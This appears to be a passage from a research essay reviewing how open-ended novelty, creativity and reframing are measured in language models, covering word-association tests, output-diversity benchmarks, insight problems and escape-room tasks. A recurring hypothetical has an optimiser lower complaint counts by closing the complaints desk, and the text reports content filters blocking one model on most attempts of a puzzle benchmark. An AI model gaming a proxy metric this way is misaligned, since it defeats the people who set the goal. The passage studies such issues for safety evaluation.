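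No finite record can prove whether a system will keep producing less predictable artifacts indefinitely. AdA, a DeepMind agent that practises in simulated worlds with 25 billion possible task variants, kept gaining new abilities for about a month of training before novelty began to plateau. An evaluator who stopped watching after two weeks would have seen no sign of that limit.

The older statistics have the same problem. Bedau and colleagues call a quantity unbounded only if it grows at least in proportion to time in the long run, so diversity that grew forever as the square root of time would count as bounded. Dolson and colleagues say that, in practice, researchers have judged boundedness by whether a line on a graph seems to flatten. They recommend finding the curve that best fits the data and checking whether it has a limit. This is more disciplined, but it still assumes that the curve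 holds beyond the data.

### Choices that decide the score

Novelty can continue indefinitely and still be trivial. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) describes a very simple system, built by Arend Hintze, that endlessly produces new entities that are statistically much the same. Researchers usually respond by requiring "interesting" novelty, a term that Packard and colleagues call vague and subjective.

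Changing how a measure is calculated can also reverse its results. *Flow-Lenia* (2025) compared versions of a simulated world in which patterns of matter move and compete. The activity scores depended partly on how much matter each world contained, and dividing the scores by total mass reversed the comparisons.

How often researchers take readings matters too. Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, used a version of evolutionary activity that adds up the squares of increases in each component's share of the mass:

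EA = Σᵢ Σₜ (pᵢ(t) − pᵢ(t−1))², counting only increases

If a component's share rises from 10% to 30% between two readings, it adds 0.2², or 0.04. With an extra reading at 20%, the same rise adds only 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02.

López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, object that measuring evolutionary activity requires choosing components arbitrarily. They also object that some of Dolson and colleagues' measures make sense only in Avida, a simulator of self-copying programs. The second objection is too strong, since Dolson and colleagues also tested their measures on bit strings. But each new simulator needs its own definitions of a component and of complexity, which makes scores hard to compare.

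López-Díaz and colleagues propose a measure, Ω, that rises when a system moves between several repeating patterns and stays in each for a while. It is zero for a system that settles into one pattern, and falls to zero for pure noise. They tested it mainly on networks of 100 on-off switches, and present it as a sign of one aspect of open-endedness rather than a complete test. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) reports that the field has no agreed standard measure.

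An evaluator applying activity statistics to a language-model agent would have to make similar choices. The components might be techniques that the agent saves in its notes and reuses, and the shadow might be a copy of the agent that keeps or deletes techniques at random. The evaluator would also have to decide how different two techniques must be to count separately, because a rule that counts small variations as new techniques could make almost any agent look inventive.

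### Recombination without reframing

A simple count of new outputs can keep rising without any reframing. Suppose a lift has 20 parts and the manager can adjust any combination of them, which gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. A manager who proposed one every minute could go on for almost two years without repeating a remedy or considering the lobby. If the manager could also string adjustments into sequences of any length, there would be no limit to the number of new proposals.

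Hughes and colleagues' definition is harder to satisfy, but it doesn't require reframing either. In their own example, AlphaGo kept surprising and teaching human players without changing the rules of Go. In Wiggins's terms, training changed how the program searched but not the space of legal games.

Soros and colleagues describe a classification that separates these cases using a written model of how a system behaves and a list of the model's concepts. Exploratory novelty fits the existing model. Expansive novelty needs a new model that uses the same concepts. Transformational novelty needs new concepts. If an evaluator's concepts are motors, doors and lift cars, a faster motor is exploratory and a new way of coordinating the cars may be expansive. Considering the boredom of people in the lobby is transformational because it adds a concept. Tim Taylor links these categories to Boden's three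 kinds of creativity. He observed in 2002 that most evolving simulations produced only "more-of-the-same" innovations.

The classification requires someone to notice when existing concepts no longer describe what the system produces. Automatic statistics are bad at this because they count only the kinds of component chosen in advance, so a tally of motor settings will not include mirrors. Ω has a similar limitation when researchers fix the list of variables beforehand. Packard and colleagues describe one way around the problem, in which a learning algorithm follows a stream of patents and identifies new clusters of technology as they form.

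Bedau and colleagues argue that the problem may be less serious than it looks, because a major innovation usually leaves traces at lower levels. When multicellular life appeared, a count of cell types would have jumped. Similarly, a manager who had run out of ideas about the lift and then began thinking about waiting would probably produce a burst of new remedies. A stalled count that suddenly recovers may therefore be a better sign of reframing than a count that never stalls, though it would not be proof, since the manager might just have received a new catalogue.

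A manager who reframed the problem once, solved it and stopped would score poorly on all these measures, even though a safety evaluator may only need to know about that one change of assumption. If the landlord keeps whatever lowers the number of complaints, closing the complaints desk will outlast every other remedy, and its activity counter will rise every month.

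## Creativity tests given to language models

Measuring continuing novelty statistically requires long runs and many decisions about what to count. Psychologists have quicker creativity tests for people, and researchers now give several of them to language models. Most are based on the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick's 1962 proposal that creative people connect concepts that others would not associate.

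### Naming unrelated words

The Divergent Association Task (DAT) asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. Olson, Nahas and colleagues introduced the test in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* (2021) and gave it to 8,914 people. They ruled out proper nouns and technical terms, and scored only the first seven valid words, which allowed for spelling mistakes. Most people finished in about a minute and a half.

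The score is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of the words, multiplied by 100. For n words w₁ to wₙ,

DAT = 100 × [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ (1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)), summed over every pair i < j

One participant's words included bag, bee, burger and feast. Multiplied by 100, the distances are 77 for bag and bee, 74 for bag and burger, 76 for bee and burger, 85 for bag and feast, 77 for bee and feast, and 61 for burger and feast, an average of 75. The participant's other three words were office, shoes and tree. Averaging over all 21 pairs gives a score of 78, about the human average. Scores can in theory range from 0 to 200 but usually fall between 65 and 90.

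To check the DAT, Olson and colleagues compared it with the Alternative Uses Task, in which people list uses for a brick or a paper clip. DAT scores correlated at 0.32 with the originality of those uses in two groups of students. In a larger online study with a shortened version of the uses task, the correlation was only 0.13. Medical Xpress' *People who are more creative can think of ideas with greater 'distances'* (2021) quotes Olson as saying that the DAT measures "only a sliver of one type of creativity".

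A list of unrelated words also has no purpose, so the score doesn't measure value. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) proposed a conditional version, the CDAT, in which every word must also relate to a cue. For the cue "rock", the words guitar, cliff and cradle are all acceptable.

### Finding a link and following a chain

In the Remote Associates Test (RAT), which Mednick designed, the test-taker sees three words and must find one that goes with all of them. For cream, skate and water, the answer is ice. The score is the number of correct answers. In *Optimally sequencing semantic search predicts creativity*, human participants had 15 seconds for each of eight puzzles.

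Qiu and Hu (2025), in *Deep Associations, High Creativity*, designed a test for language models called PACE, based on chains of associations. It has four steps:

1. Give the model a seed word and ask for three words associated with it.
2. Ask the model to continue from each of the three, making three chains of 20 words in which each new word relates only to the one before.
3. For every word after the first, average its distance from all the earlier words in the chain.
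4. Average the results over the chain, the three chains and all 110 seed words.

If D(i, j) is the distance between words i and j, a chain of L words scores

A = [1 / (L − 1)] × Σᵢ₌₂ᴸ [1 / (i − 1)] × Σⱼ₍ⱼ﹤ᵢ₎ D(i, j)

Suppose a chain has three words. The second is 0.6 from the first, and the third is 0.9 from the first and 0.5 from the second. The second word scores 0.6, the third scores 0.7, and the chain scores 0.65.

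Starting from "candle", Gemini 2.5 Pro continued with "blackout", "darkness", "night", "sleep" and "dream", and its full chain scored 0.79. A professional actor continued with "flame", "basketball", "dad", "lucky" and "Irish", and scored 0.83.

Across 30 models, Qiu and Hu found a rank correlation of 0.74 between PACE and Chatbot Arena's creative-writing ranking, which is based on users' votes. But PACE also correlated at 0.66 with the Arena's overall ranking, so it may partly measure general ability.

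### Counting different answers

None of these tests compares one attempt with the next. Researchers have to collect many answers to the same question to measure output diversity, which is how much a model's answers differ from one another.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended questions from real conversations with ChatGPT and asked more than 70 models each question 50 times. They averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs of a model's answers to a question. For the 25 models they report in detail, this average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models produced the same sentence.

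A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how answers with different ideas would score. Jiang and colleagues gave only a rough reference point, reporting that answers to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same question with different ideas also exceeded 0.8. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same question, but some of it is real, since pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river.

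*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports that individual models repeat themselves in 13 languages, using three embedding models and a separate measure of shared words. The finding therefore does not depend on a single measure, but the size of the repetition relative to human repetition is less certain.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) uses a trained classifier to sort answers into groups instead of setting a similarity threshold. Two answers belong in the same group if a user who has seen one would be unlikely to benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new names does not count as different. The number of groups among k answers is called distinct_k.

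They also scored usefulness, on the assumption that after each answer the user asks for another with probability p, which they set at 0.8:

utility_k = [(1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ)] × Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ pⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the quality of answer i from 1 to 10, and newᵢ is 1 if the answer starts a new group and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model answers the slow-lift problem with a faster motor, then a more powerful motor, then mirrors in the lobby, and these answers have quality scores of 8, 8 and 6. If the two motors count as one group, distinct₃ is 2 and utility₃ is (0.2 / 0.488) × (8 + 0 + 0.64 × 6), or about 4.9. Closing the complaints desk would also start a new group, and whether it added to the utility would depend on the model that rates quality.

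Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,100 prompts. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o gave on average 2.0 and 2.9 distinct answers out of ten. Larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones. The Llama model with 405 billion parameters averaged 3.2 distinct answers, while the one with 1 billion averaged 6.7. Some of the small model's variety probably came from errors, since its utility score was lower. But the smallest Gemma 2 model scored higher than the larger Gemma 2 models on both variety and utility. These models are old now, but Davydov and colleagues found a similar pattern with their novelty score. Both measures are therefore less useful as a warning of dangerous capability, because scores can fall as models get larger.

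### What the tests predict

Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, gave the DAT, CDAT, RAT and PACE to 55 models from ten developers. (Schapiro also co-wrote the theory that ranks constraints by how many others depend on them.) They compared the scores with results on seven benchmarks. Three cover creative writing. Chatbot Arena uses votes, while EQ-Bench and Mazur use model judges. Two cover output diversity, using data from *Artificial Hivemind* and *NoveltyBench*. Another, LiveIdeaBench, asks for a research idea based on one keyword.

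The seventh benchmark, Kombine, comes from *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025). Models must connect unrelated things, such as a blue whale and a mattress, and invent something from the connection, which is combinational creativity in Boden's terms. One model compared barnacles on whales to dust mites on mattresses and proposed a drone, based on the vacuum cleaner, that grooms whales.

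Schapiro and colleagues report two numbers, validity and specificity, for each pairing of a test with a benchmark. Validity is the correlation between models' test scores and their benchmark scores. To calculate specificity, they fit a straight line that predicts benchmark scores from results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge and reasoning exam. They subtract the prediction from each model's benchmark score and correlate the test scores with the remainders. If models with a certain exam result typically score 1,300 for creative writing and one of them scores 1,340, its remainder is 40, and a specific test would tend to give that model a high score.

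The table shows validity followed by specificity. A dagger marks values that are statistically significant.

| Benchmark | DAT | RAT | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: Chatbot Arena | 0.49† / 0.39† | 0.62† / 0.15 | 0.71† / 0.41† |
| Writing: EQ-Bench | 0.76† / 0.53† | 0.44† / 0.08 | 0.71† / 0.30 |
| Writing: Mazur | 0.61† / 0.68† | 0.51† / 0.28 | 0.76† / 0.52† |
| Diversity: Hivemind | 0.30 / −0.01 | −0.24 / −0.12 | −0.05 / 0.07 |
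| Diversity: NoveltyBench | 0.06 / 0.08 | −0.02 / −0.01 | 0.10 / 0.17 |
| Combination: Kombine | 0.69† / 0.32 | 0.58† / 0.14 | 0.70† / 0.22 |
| Research ideas: LiveIdeaBench | 0.23 / 0.20 | 0.23 / 0.07 | 0.44† / 0.28 |

The RAT predicted creative writing, but the relationship was no longer significant once Schapiro and colleagues controlled for general capability. An evaluator who already has a model's exam results would therefore learn little more from the RAT. The CDAT, which is missing from the table, predicted none of the seven benchmarks.

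The DAT did best on creative writing, where it was the only test with significant validity and specificity on all three benchmarks. This result depends on averaging the scores from three embedding models. With GloVe alone, the embedding model Olson and colleagues used, the DAT's specificity was significant only on the Mazur benchmark.

No test predicted output diversity, but the evidence here is weaker because only 25 to 27 of the models had diversity scores. With so few models, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant, so the DAT's correlation of 0.30 on the Hivemind data doesn't rule out a modest link. Controlling for capability reduced that correlation to about zero.

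### The ceiling on specificity

Schapiro and colleagues also proved a limit on how specific a test can be. Let X be the test score, Y the benchmark score and G the benchmark score predicted from capability, all rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let v be the correlation between X and Y (the validity), a the correlation between X and G, and R the correlation between Y and G, with R > 0.

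1. Capability accounts for the part of Y equal to R × G. The remainder is Y − RG, and its standard deviation is √(1 − R²).
2. The covariance of X with this remainder is v − aR. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the specificity, s = (v − aR) / √(1 − R²).
3. To make s as large as possible, the test should have the lowest possible correlation with capability, a.
4. But a cannot take any value. If X closely follows Y, and Y closely follows G, then X must follow G to some extent. For any three correlations, 1 + 2vaR − v² − a² − R² must be at least 0. Solving for a shows that it cannot be lower than vR − √((1 − R²)(1 − v²)).
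5. Putting this lowest value into the formula for s gives the ceiling: s ≤ v√(1 − R²) + R√(1 − v²).

For a perfectly valid test, v is 1 and the second term disappears. Chatbot Arena's creative-writing score correlates at 0.87 with MMLU-Pro, so the ceiling is √(1 − 0.87²), or about 0.49. A test that measured the creative-writing score perfectly would rank models exactly as that score does, so it would correlate just as strongly with general capability.

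The RAT's specificity was 0.15, which the ceiling does not explain. Its validity on the same benchmark was 0.62, and at that level the formula allows a specificity of up to 0.99, because an imperfect test could be measuring exactly the part of writing skill that capability doesn't explain.

*NoveltyBench* utility correlates at only −0.32 with MMLU-Pro, which gives a perfect test a ceiling of about 0.95. An evaluator looking for something beyond general skill is more likely to find it on a benchmark like this than on one more strongly correlated with MMLU-Pro.

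If better reasoning is part of what makes a model creative, subtracting capability removes some real creativity along with the confounding. This is acceptable when the goal is to learn what a test adds to existing exams, but a test with low specificity may still measure something creative.

### A high score from a simple program

To show how little the DAT requires, Schapiro and colleagues wrote a short greedy algorithm that only looks up distances between words. It starts with a random noun from a list of about 42,000, then repeatedly adds the noun with the lowest average similarity to those already chosen. Over 120 runs it averaged 94.1, compared with 81.1 for the language models and 78.4 for people. The algorithm's lead over people is large, though the comparison is approximate because the human scores use only GloVe and the others are averages over three embedding models.

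A language model could get a high score from a memorised list. GPT-5.4, the top scorer, included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers at the ordinary randomness setting and in all 40 at the highest. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came fifth, used "justice" in every answer. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports that "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" are among the words that Llama, Phi and Qwen models use most. The DAT scores each list separately, so a model that gave the same high-scoring list 40 times would not be penalised for repeating it.

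Some of this repetition comes from instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Schapiro and colleagues compared five models before and after it. The average DAT score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, while the number of distinct words in 40 answers fell from 296 to 97. One Mistral model went from 351 different words to 15, with "apple" in every list, yet its score rose. Schapiro and colleagues call this pattern "jagged creativity", meaning that a model can be good at producing one unusual answer but bad at producing many different ones.

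### Repetition is not inability

A model that always compares time to a river may still be able to give other answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked three models for another answer while keeping the earlier ones in view, all three roughly matched the diversity of eight human writers, who were members of the research team. A system prompt asking for unique answers helped only slightly. The models rarely gave their other answers without being shown what to avoid.

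Poetry gives similar evidence on a larger scale. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1.1 million poems with 16 open models. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of all rhymes used. Yet each model rhymed at least 3,794 different words across its poems.

These studies measure propensity more than ability. An evaluator testing ability should look for rare answers. If a model proposes changing the lobby in 1 answer out of 500, ten samples have a 98% chance of missing it, while a thousand samples have an 86% chance of including it. The average similarity between answers would be much the same either way.

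A model can also reframe a problem without producing diverse answers. If it answered the lift problem 50 times with mirrors in the lobby, it would drop the same assumption each time and have almost no output diversity. The manager who keeps trying new combinations of lift parts produces diverse answers without reframing the problem. Schapiro and colleagues note Mednick's similar point that a person with a few fixed associations can still be creative if other people don't share them.

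Repetition matters when people run many copies of a model, or several models, hoping for independent ideas. In the latest Kombine results, which include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, one in five inventions reused two or more properties that another model had invented for the same item. This overlap makes an extra copy less likely to find a new frame, but it doesn't show that any one model can't find one. Success when asked again doesn't show that models can reframe either, because naming a second car or capital city doesn't require changing an assumption.

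### A cheap test of something else

The best argument for the word tests is that they cost very little. Schapiro and colleagues spent about $150 on model usage for the whole study, including development, and needed no human raters for the word tests. The DAT and PACE also still helped predict creative writing after controlling for general capability, so a developer could reasonably use them to compare versions of a writing assistant. An evaluator could run them on every new model and investigate any sudden change in scores.

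A change in these scores would still be weak evidence about reframing, because none of the tests was designed to detect changed assumptions. The DAT and PACE give the model no problem to reframe. Their instructions fix the rules, and an answer that departed from them, such as a phrase instead of a noun, would be discarded. The diversity benchmarks compare answers with one another but don't identify the assumptions behind them.

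The RAT comes slightly closer, since a solver may have to abandon the first meaning of a word to find the link. But only the answer in its key counts as correct. The psychologist Dean Simonton has objected that a test of remote associations should have no predetermined answers. Like Luke and Cronin, Schapiro and colleagues think researchers have neglected transformational creativity, and they recommend designing tasks for it.

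## Problems that need a change of representation

Psychologists have tested reframing more directly, with problems that are hard until the solver sees them differently and easy afterwards. In a standard account of this change, which they call insight, the solver gets stuck, then represents the problem in a new way that makes a solution easier to find. Researchers have adapted several of these problems for language models. Unlike the word tests, these problems give the model something to reframe.

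### Candles and water jars

In Karl Duncker's candle problem, people struggle to see the box of tacks as a shelf because they think of it as a container. Psychologists call this functional fixedness. *Trapped by Expectations* (Liu, Karimnazarov and White, 2025) reviews later work on it. Adamson confirmed that seeing an object in its usual role makes other uses harder to think of. To counter this, McCaffrey suggested breaking the object into parts and considering each part's properties apart from its function.

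A related difficulty is mental set, the habit of reusing a method that has worked before. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 by asking people to measure out an exact amount of water using three jars.

| Problem | Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Target | B − A − 2C | A − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| First test | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Second test | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

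In the practice problem, the solver fills jar B, then pours off enough to fill A once and C twice. After several problems like this, many people use the same method on the first test, although filling A and pouring off C is quicker. On the second test the practised method fails, and some people get stuck on a problem that newcomers find easy. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes a similar effect in experts, whose knowledge directs their attention to familiar kinds of solution.

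The candle problem requires the solver to drop an assumption about what the box is for, whereas the water jar problems require only a new method. In Wiggins's terms, a new method changes T, the rules for searching a conceptual space, but not R, the rules that define the space.

A solver can also succeed without either change, by working harder. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) analyzes this in terms of the effort a problem requires, meaning the search, memory and planning needed for the least demanding solution the solver can build from the ideas it already has. A bottleneck is then a signal to look for a new representation. If the least demanding solution takes 60 units of effort and a better representation would reduce that to 10, looking for one is worthwhile as long as it takes less than 50. For an evaluator, a correct answer therefore shows reframing only if the old approach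 would have required too much effort, and a model with a lot of computing power can carry out many old approaches.

### Habits that stop working

*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and two Llama models on 12 equations. Six were like 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, where the model has to add up the left side and subtract 3. The other six had a shortcut. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, for example, the 7s cancel, so the model only needs to add 5 and 9. If the models formed a mental set, seeing the longer problems first should have made them worse at the ones with a shortcut.

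It mostly helped. GPT-4o's score on the shortcut problems rose from 0.33 to 0.66, and only the smallest model's score fell, from 0.16 to 0. Each set had six problems, so a difference of 0.16 is one answer. When told to reason step by step, the models took three steps per problem instead of one, which Haq and colleagues interpret as a mental set. But the models took three steps regardless of the order of the problems, so the instruction itself is a simpler explanation.

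*MemTrapBench* (2026) is a stronger attempt to create a habit. The tested model applies one complicated strategy for 30 to 40 turns of conversation, then gets a problem that looks similar but has a simple solution. A language model writes these conversations, and its instructions say the objective is "to prove" that models develop a mental set. Items written for that purpose can show that the trap exists, but not how often a model would meet it in ordinary work.

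In both tests the old method still gives the right answer, but in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) it stops working. An agent has to find out which objects switch on a detector. At first, objects A and B switch it on together. Once the agent has confirmed this several times, the rule changes without warning, and a different object, such as C, is enough on its own. The agent then has to give up both its rule and the assumption that there is one stable rule. This was difficult for all three agent designs in the study.

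This is closer to reframing, because nobody had told the agent that the rule was stable. But the agent can see from the detector's failure that something is wrong. A building manager who fits a faster motor may get no such signal, because the motor does reduce complaints a little.

### Reframing out of habit

In a popular riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) altered 30 popular riddles to remove the trick, for example by having the cowboy leave on Monday. Nine models answered every version ten times, and 100 people answered six items each.

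| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% correct | 50.7% correct |
| People | 50.5% correct | 80.5% correct |

The models often gave a clever interpretation when the plain one was right, probably in large part because they remembered the original riddles. Given the first 40% of each original, models completed up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Models that remembered more riddles also did better on the originals, with a rank correlation of 0.88. A model that remembered a particular riddle was more likely to solve it and less likely to solve the altered version.

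The models had little chance to notice the change, because none used extended reasoning and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the plain interpretation for most altered riddles, so the problem may be smaller in the newest models.

Evaluators can use the same design with other problems. The slow lift is a well-known example, so a model that suggests mirrors may be remembering it. A matched version could say that tenants are complaining because the doors jam. A model that suggests mirrors for both versions has probably learned the anecdote.

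### Tools with a second use

In Qian, Han and colleagues' *EscapeBench* (2024), models play text versions of online escape-room games. They can move between scenes, click on things, type in codes, use tools and combine two tools into one. Many of the solutions resemble the candle problem. In one, the player uses soap to free a rusty zip. In another, the player grinds chalk with a pestle, dusts a mirror with the powder and lifts a fingerprint with tape. A player who makes no progress for 50 actions gets help.

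The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, needed an average of 9.0 hints and 690 steps per game, while people needed 4.3 hints and 258 steps. The most efficient solutions averaged 108 steps.

The researchers then added two modules to the agent. Reflection keeps a list of unsolved tasks and failed attempts, and Foresight makes the model propose and assess uses for a tool before acting. With both, GPT-4o's average fell from 10.3 hints to 5.0. In a separate comparison at normal difficulty, it needed 9.8 hints with neither module, 6.8 with only Reflection and 7.2 with only Foresight.

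The basic agent could hold only ten entries in working memory and often repeated actions that had just failed. Better record-keeping therefore helped at least as much as prompting for new uses. This suggests that imagination explained only part of the gap between models and people. An evaluator who tested only the basic agent would have underestimated GPT-4o.

Some of the same researchers have since tested tool choice separately from the rest of the game. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) contains 14,000 tasks in which a model reads descriptions of household objects and their parts, then chooses the object and part that would do a job. For example, the tip of a key can open a sealed box. This is close to McCaffrey's remedy, except that the researchers have already broken the objects into parts. Ten models chose the right object in 51% of tasks on average, but the right object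 and part in only 19%. GPT-5.2 chose both correctly in 18% of tasks, compared with 26% for the open model Qwen3-32B.

These figures depend on the answer key. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to list possible uses for each part, chose one use as the answer, and had the model write a situation that called for it. A language model then checked for better alternatives. GPT-5.2 later agreed with this key in fewer than one task in five, which may be because the intended use is well hidden or because other uses are about as good.

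Either way, a model gets no credit for finding its own workable use. *EscapeBench* has the same limitation, because the game responds only to uses that its designers programmed. Evaluators looking for warning signs most need to see the reframings that nobody listed. They also need a record of answers like closing the complaints desk, which a fixed answer key would mark wrong.

### When nobody states the question

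*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) gives models puzzles without stating the question. In one, the model reads ten fragments of a shipping record and has to work out what the record requires, which is either to register or to hold a consignment, according to a rule in the documents. A program generates new puzzles whenever needed, which makes memorising the answers much harder, and proves that each puzzle has exactly one solution. Each puzzle also has a version that states the question, so researchers can measure the effect of leaving it out.

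Across 25 models, including the GPT-6 family, success rates on tasks without a stated question ranged from about 4% to 80%, with GPT-6 Astra the highest. Claude Opus 5.5 was second at recovering the facts but completed only 22% of these tasks. Most models scored 9 to 37 percentage points lower without the question, although GPT-6 Sol scored 14 points higher. Content filters lowered some scores. They blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts, and three other Claude models on between a quarter and a third of attempts.

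This is the best evidence here about recent models. It shows that skill at answering stated questions is a poor predictor of skill at finding unstated ones. But finding a question differs from reframing one. The models start with almost no view of the problem to give up, and the puzzle's author has already decided what the question is.

### The same task in other words

In all these tests, a model that fails might be unable to find the new representation or unable to use it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, studied only the second ability, by giving eight models problems that another model had rewritten. The 1,064 problems in the main study came from eight benchmarks in mathematics, logic and programming. There were three kinds of rewrite:

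- Decomposition spells out the intermediate goals.
- Typed reformulation presents the task as a different kind of reasoning, such as verification or planning.
- Concept reduction removes the story and states the important relations, at three levels of abstraction.

Each rewrite had to keep the original meaning, constraints, goal and set of correct answers, and the rewriting model did not see the answer. Two people checked whether 240 rewrites followed these rules, and their judgments matched on 95% of them.

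The models' accuracy ranged from 42.5% to 63.6% on the original problems and from 80.0% to 86.4% with the best version of each problem. The average gain was 27.6 percentage points.

That gain is inflated because the researchers picked the best version after seeing the results. A model got credit if it was right on the original or any of the rewrites, and nobody could choose that way without knowing the answers. Extra attempts also give a model more chances to succeed by luck. A model with a 40% chance of success on each of six independent attempts would get at least one right 95% of the time.

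Real attempts by one model are far from independent, so the researchers measured the effect of luck on GPT-4o-mini.

| What counted as a success | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attempt at the original | 43.7% |
| Any of three attempts at the original | 50.3% |
| Any of six attempts at the original | 54.8% |
| The original or any of five free paraphrases | 60.3% |
| The original or any of a fixed set of rewrites | 76.0% |

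Free paraphrases produced 16.6 points of the 32.3-point gain, or about half. The remainder suggests that the structured rewrites did more than reword the problems. However, these controls covered only one model, which was one of the two that gained most from rewriting.

Decomposition gives a cleaner estimate because each problem had only one decomposed version, so the result didn't depend on choosing among rewrites. It raised average accuracy from 56.0% to 60.5%, but more than half of that increase came from GPT-4o-mini, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell.

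The right kind of rewrite depended on the problem. Decomposition raised accuracy on classification problems by 16.7 points, for instance, while typed reformulation lowered it by 23.6. Zhang and colleagues turned these patterns into a rule and tried it on another 1,064 problems. GPT-4o decided which problems to rewrite and how, with or without the rule in its prompt. A third method chose at random, in the same proportions as the rule.

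| How the rewrites were chosen | Problems rewritten | Change in accuracy on those problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o unaided | 208 | −5.6 points |
| At random | 193 | +0.8 points |
| GPT-4o with the learned rule | 199 | +11.0 points |

The rule left most problems unchanged, so it raised accuracy on the whole set by only about 2 points. Its largest gain on rewritten problems was 31.2 points, for Llama-3.1-8B, and its smallest was 2.0, for GPT-5-mini. The new problems came from the same benchmarks, so the rule might not work elsewhere.

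The comparison with unaided choice may also be unfair. A filter removed poor rewrites under the rule and under random choice, but the description of the unaided method doesn't include one, so some of the unaided loss may come from bad rewrites rather than bad choices. Random choice is the fairer comparison, and the rule still beat it by about 10 points.

### Using a frame and finding one

These gains show that a model can benefit from a new representation, but not that it can find one. If someone asks a model how to make waiting for a lift less annoying and it suggests mirrors, the model has worked well within that frame, but the person who wrote the question found the frame. Zhang and colleagues' rules would not allow this rewrite, because it changes the stated goal. Their rewrites change only the wording or the representation, which are the first two steps on the scale of reframing.

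GPT-4o's unaided choices come closer to finding a frame, but it was choosing from three given options and is now an old model. An evaluator could test finding a frame and using one separately by giving a model the original problem, then the problem with a good frame supplied, then the original problem with an instruction to write its own frame first. If only the supplied frame helped, the model's weakness would be in finding frames.

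Shin and colleagues' 2024 experiment did ask for new frames, but from designers with GPT-4o's help. The researchers randomly assigned the 280 designers to one of three design problems and one of four ways of working:

- without a model;
- in free conversation with GPT-4o;
- with frames that GPT-4o had generated directly;
- with GPT-4o's help at each stage of a nine-step process that the design researcher Kees Dorst had described.

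Fifteen participants who had scored well on a quiz about reframing then rated the results. The researchers found no significant overall gain from GPT-4o. However, when designers used the model, the more competent ones produced more novel frames than the less competent ones, a gap that did not appear without it.

The study had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a small one. The raters also judged only what the designers submitted, so a good frame that GPT-4o suggested but a designer ignored would not have affected the ratings.

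### Looking for the change itself

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, sometimes including remarks that can look like insight, such as "Wait, let's re-evaluate". In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used GPT-4o to look for changes of strategy in more than a million pieces of working, mostly from small Qwen and Llama models, and found them in about 6%.

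On mathematics problems, the smallest Qwen model was right 14% of the time when it changed strategy and 33% when it didn't. The model may change strategy because it is already failing, so this doesn't prove that changing strategy does harm. The pattern was reversed on cryptic crosswords, where the solver has to see past a misleading clue: 20% of answers were correct after a change and 10% otherwise. That difference was not significant once the researchers controlled for the clue and the randomness setting. An evaluator who counted remarks like "wait" would therefore often be counting signs that the model is struggling.

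In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) looked instead for changes in a model's internal activity. They gave QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, puzzles about stacking blocks. In the disguised version, unrelated words replace the names of the actions, so "pick up" might become "attack", but the rules stay the same. QwQ solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and 35% of those with one set of replacement names. Across 15 sets of names, its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%. As with the box of tacks, familiar meanings interfered, and QwQ did worst when the new names suggested a coherent subject of their own, such as gardening.

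The researchers recorded the model's internal vector (a list of numbers) for each action at regular intervals as the model worked. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, the vectors for the same action under different names became more alike. The model was increasingly representing what the action did rather than what its name usually meant.

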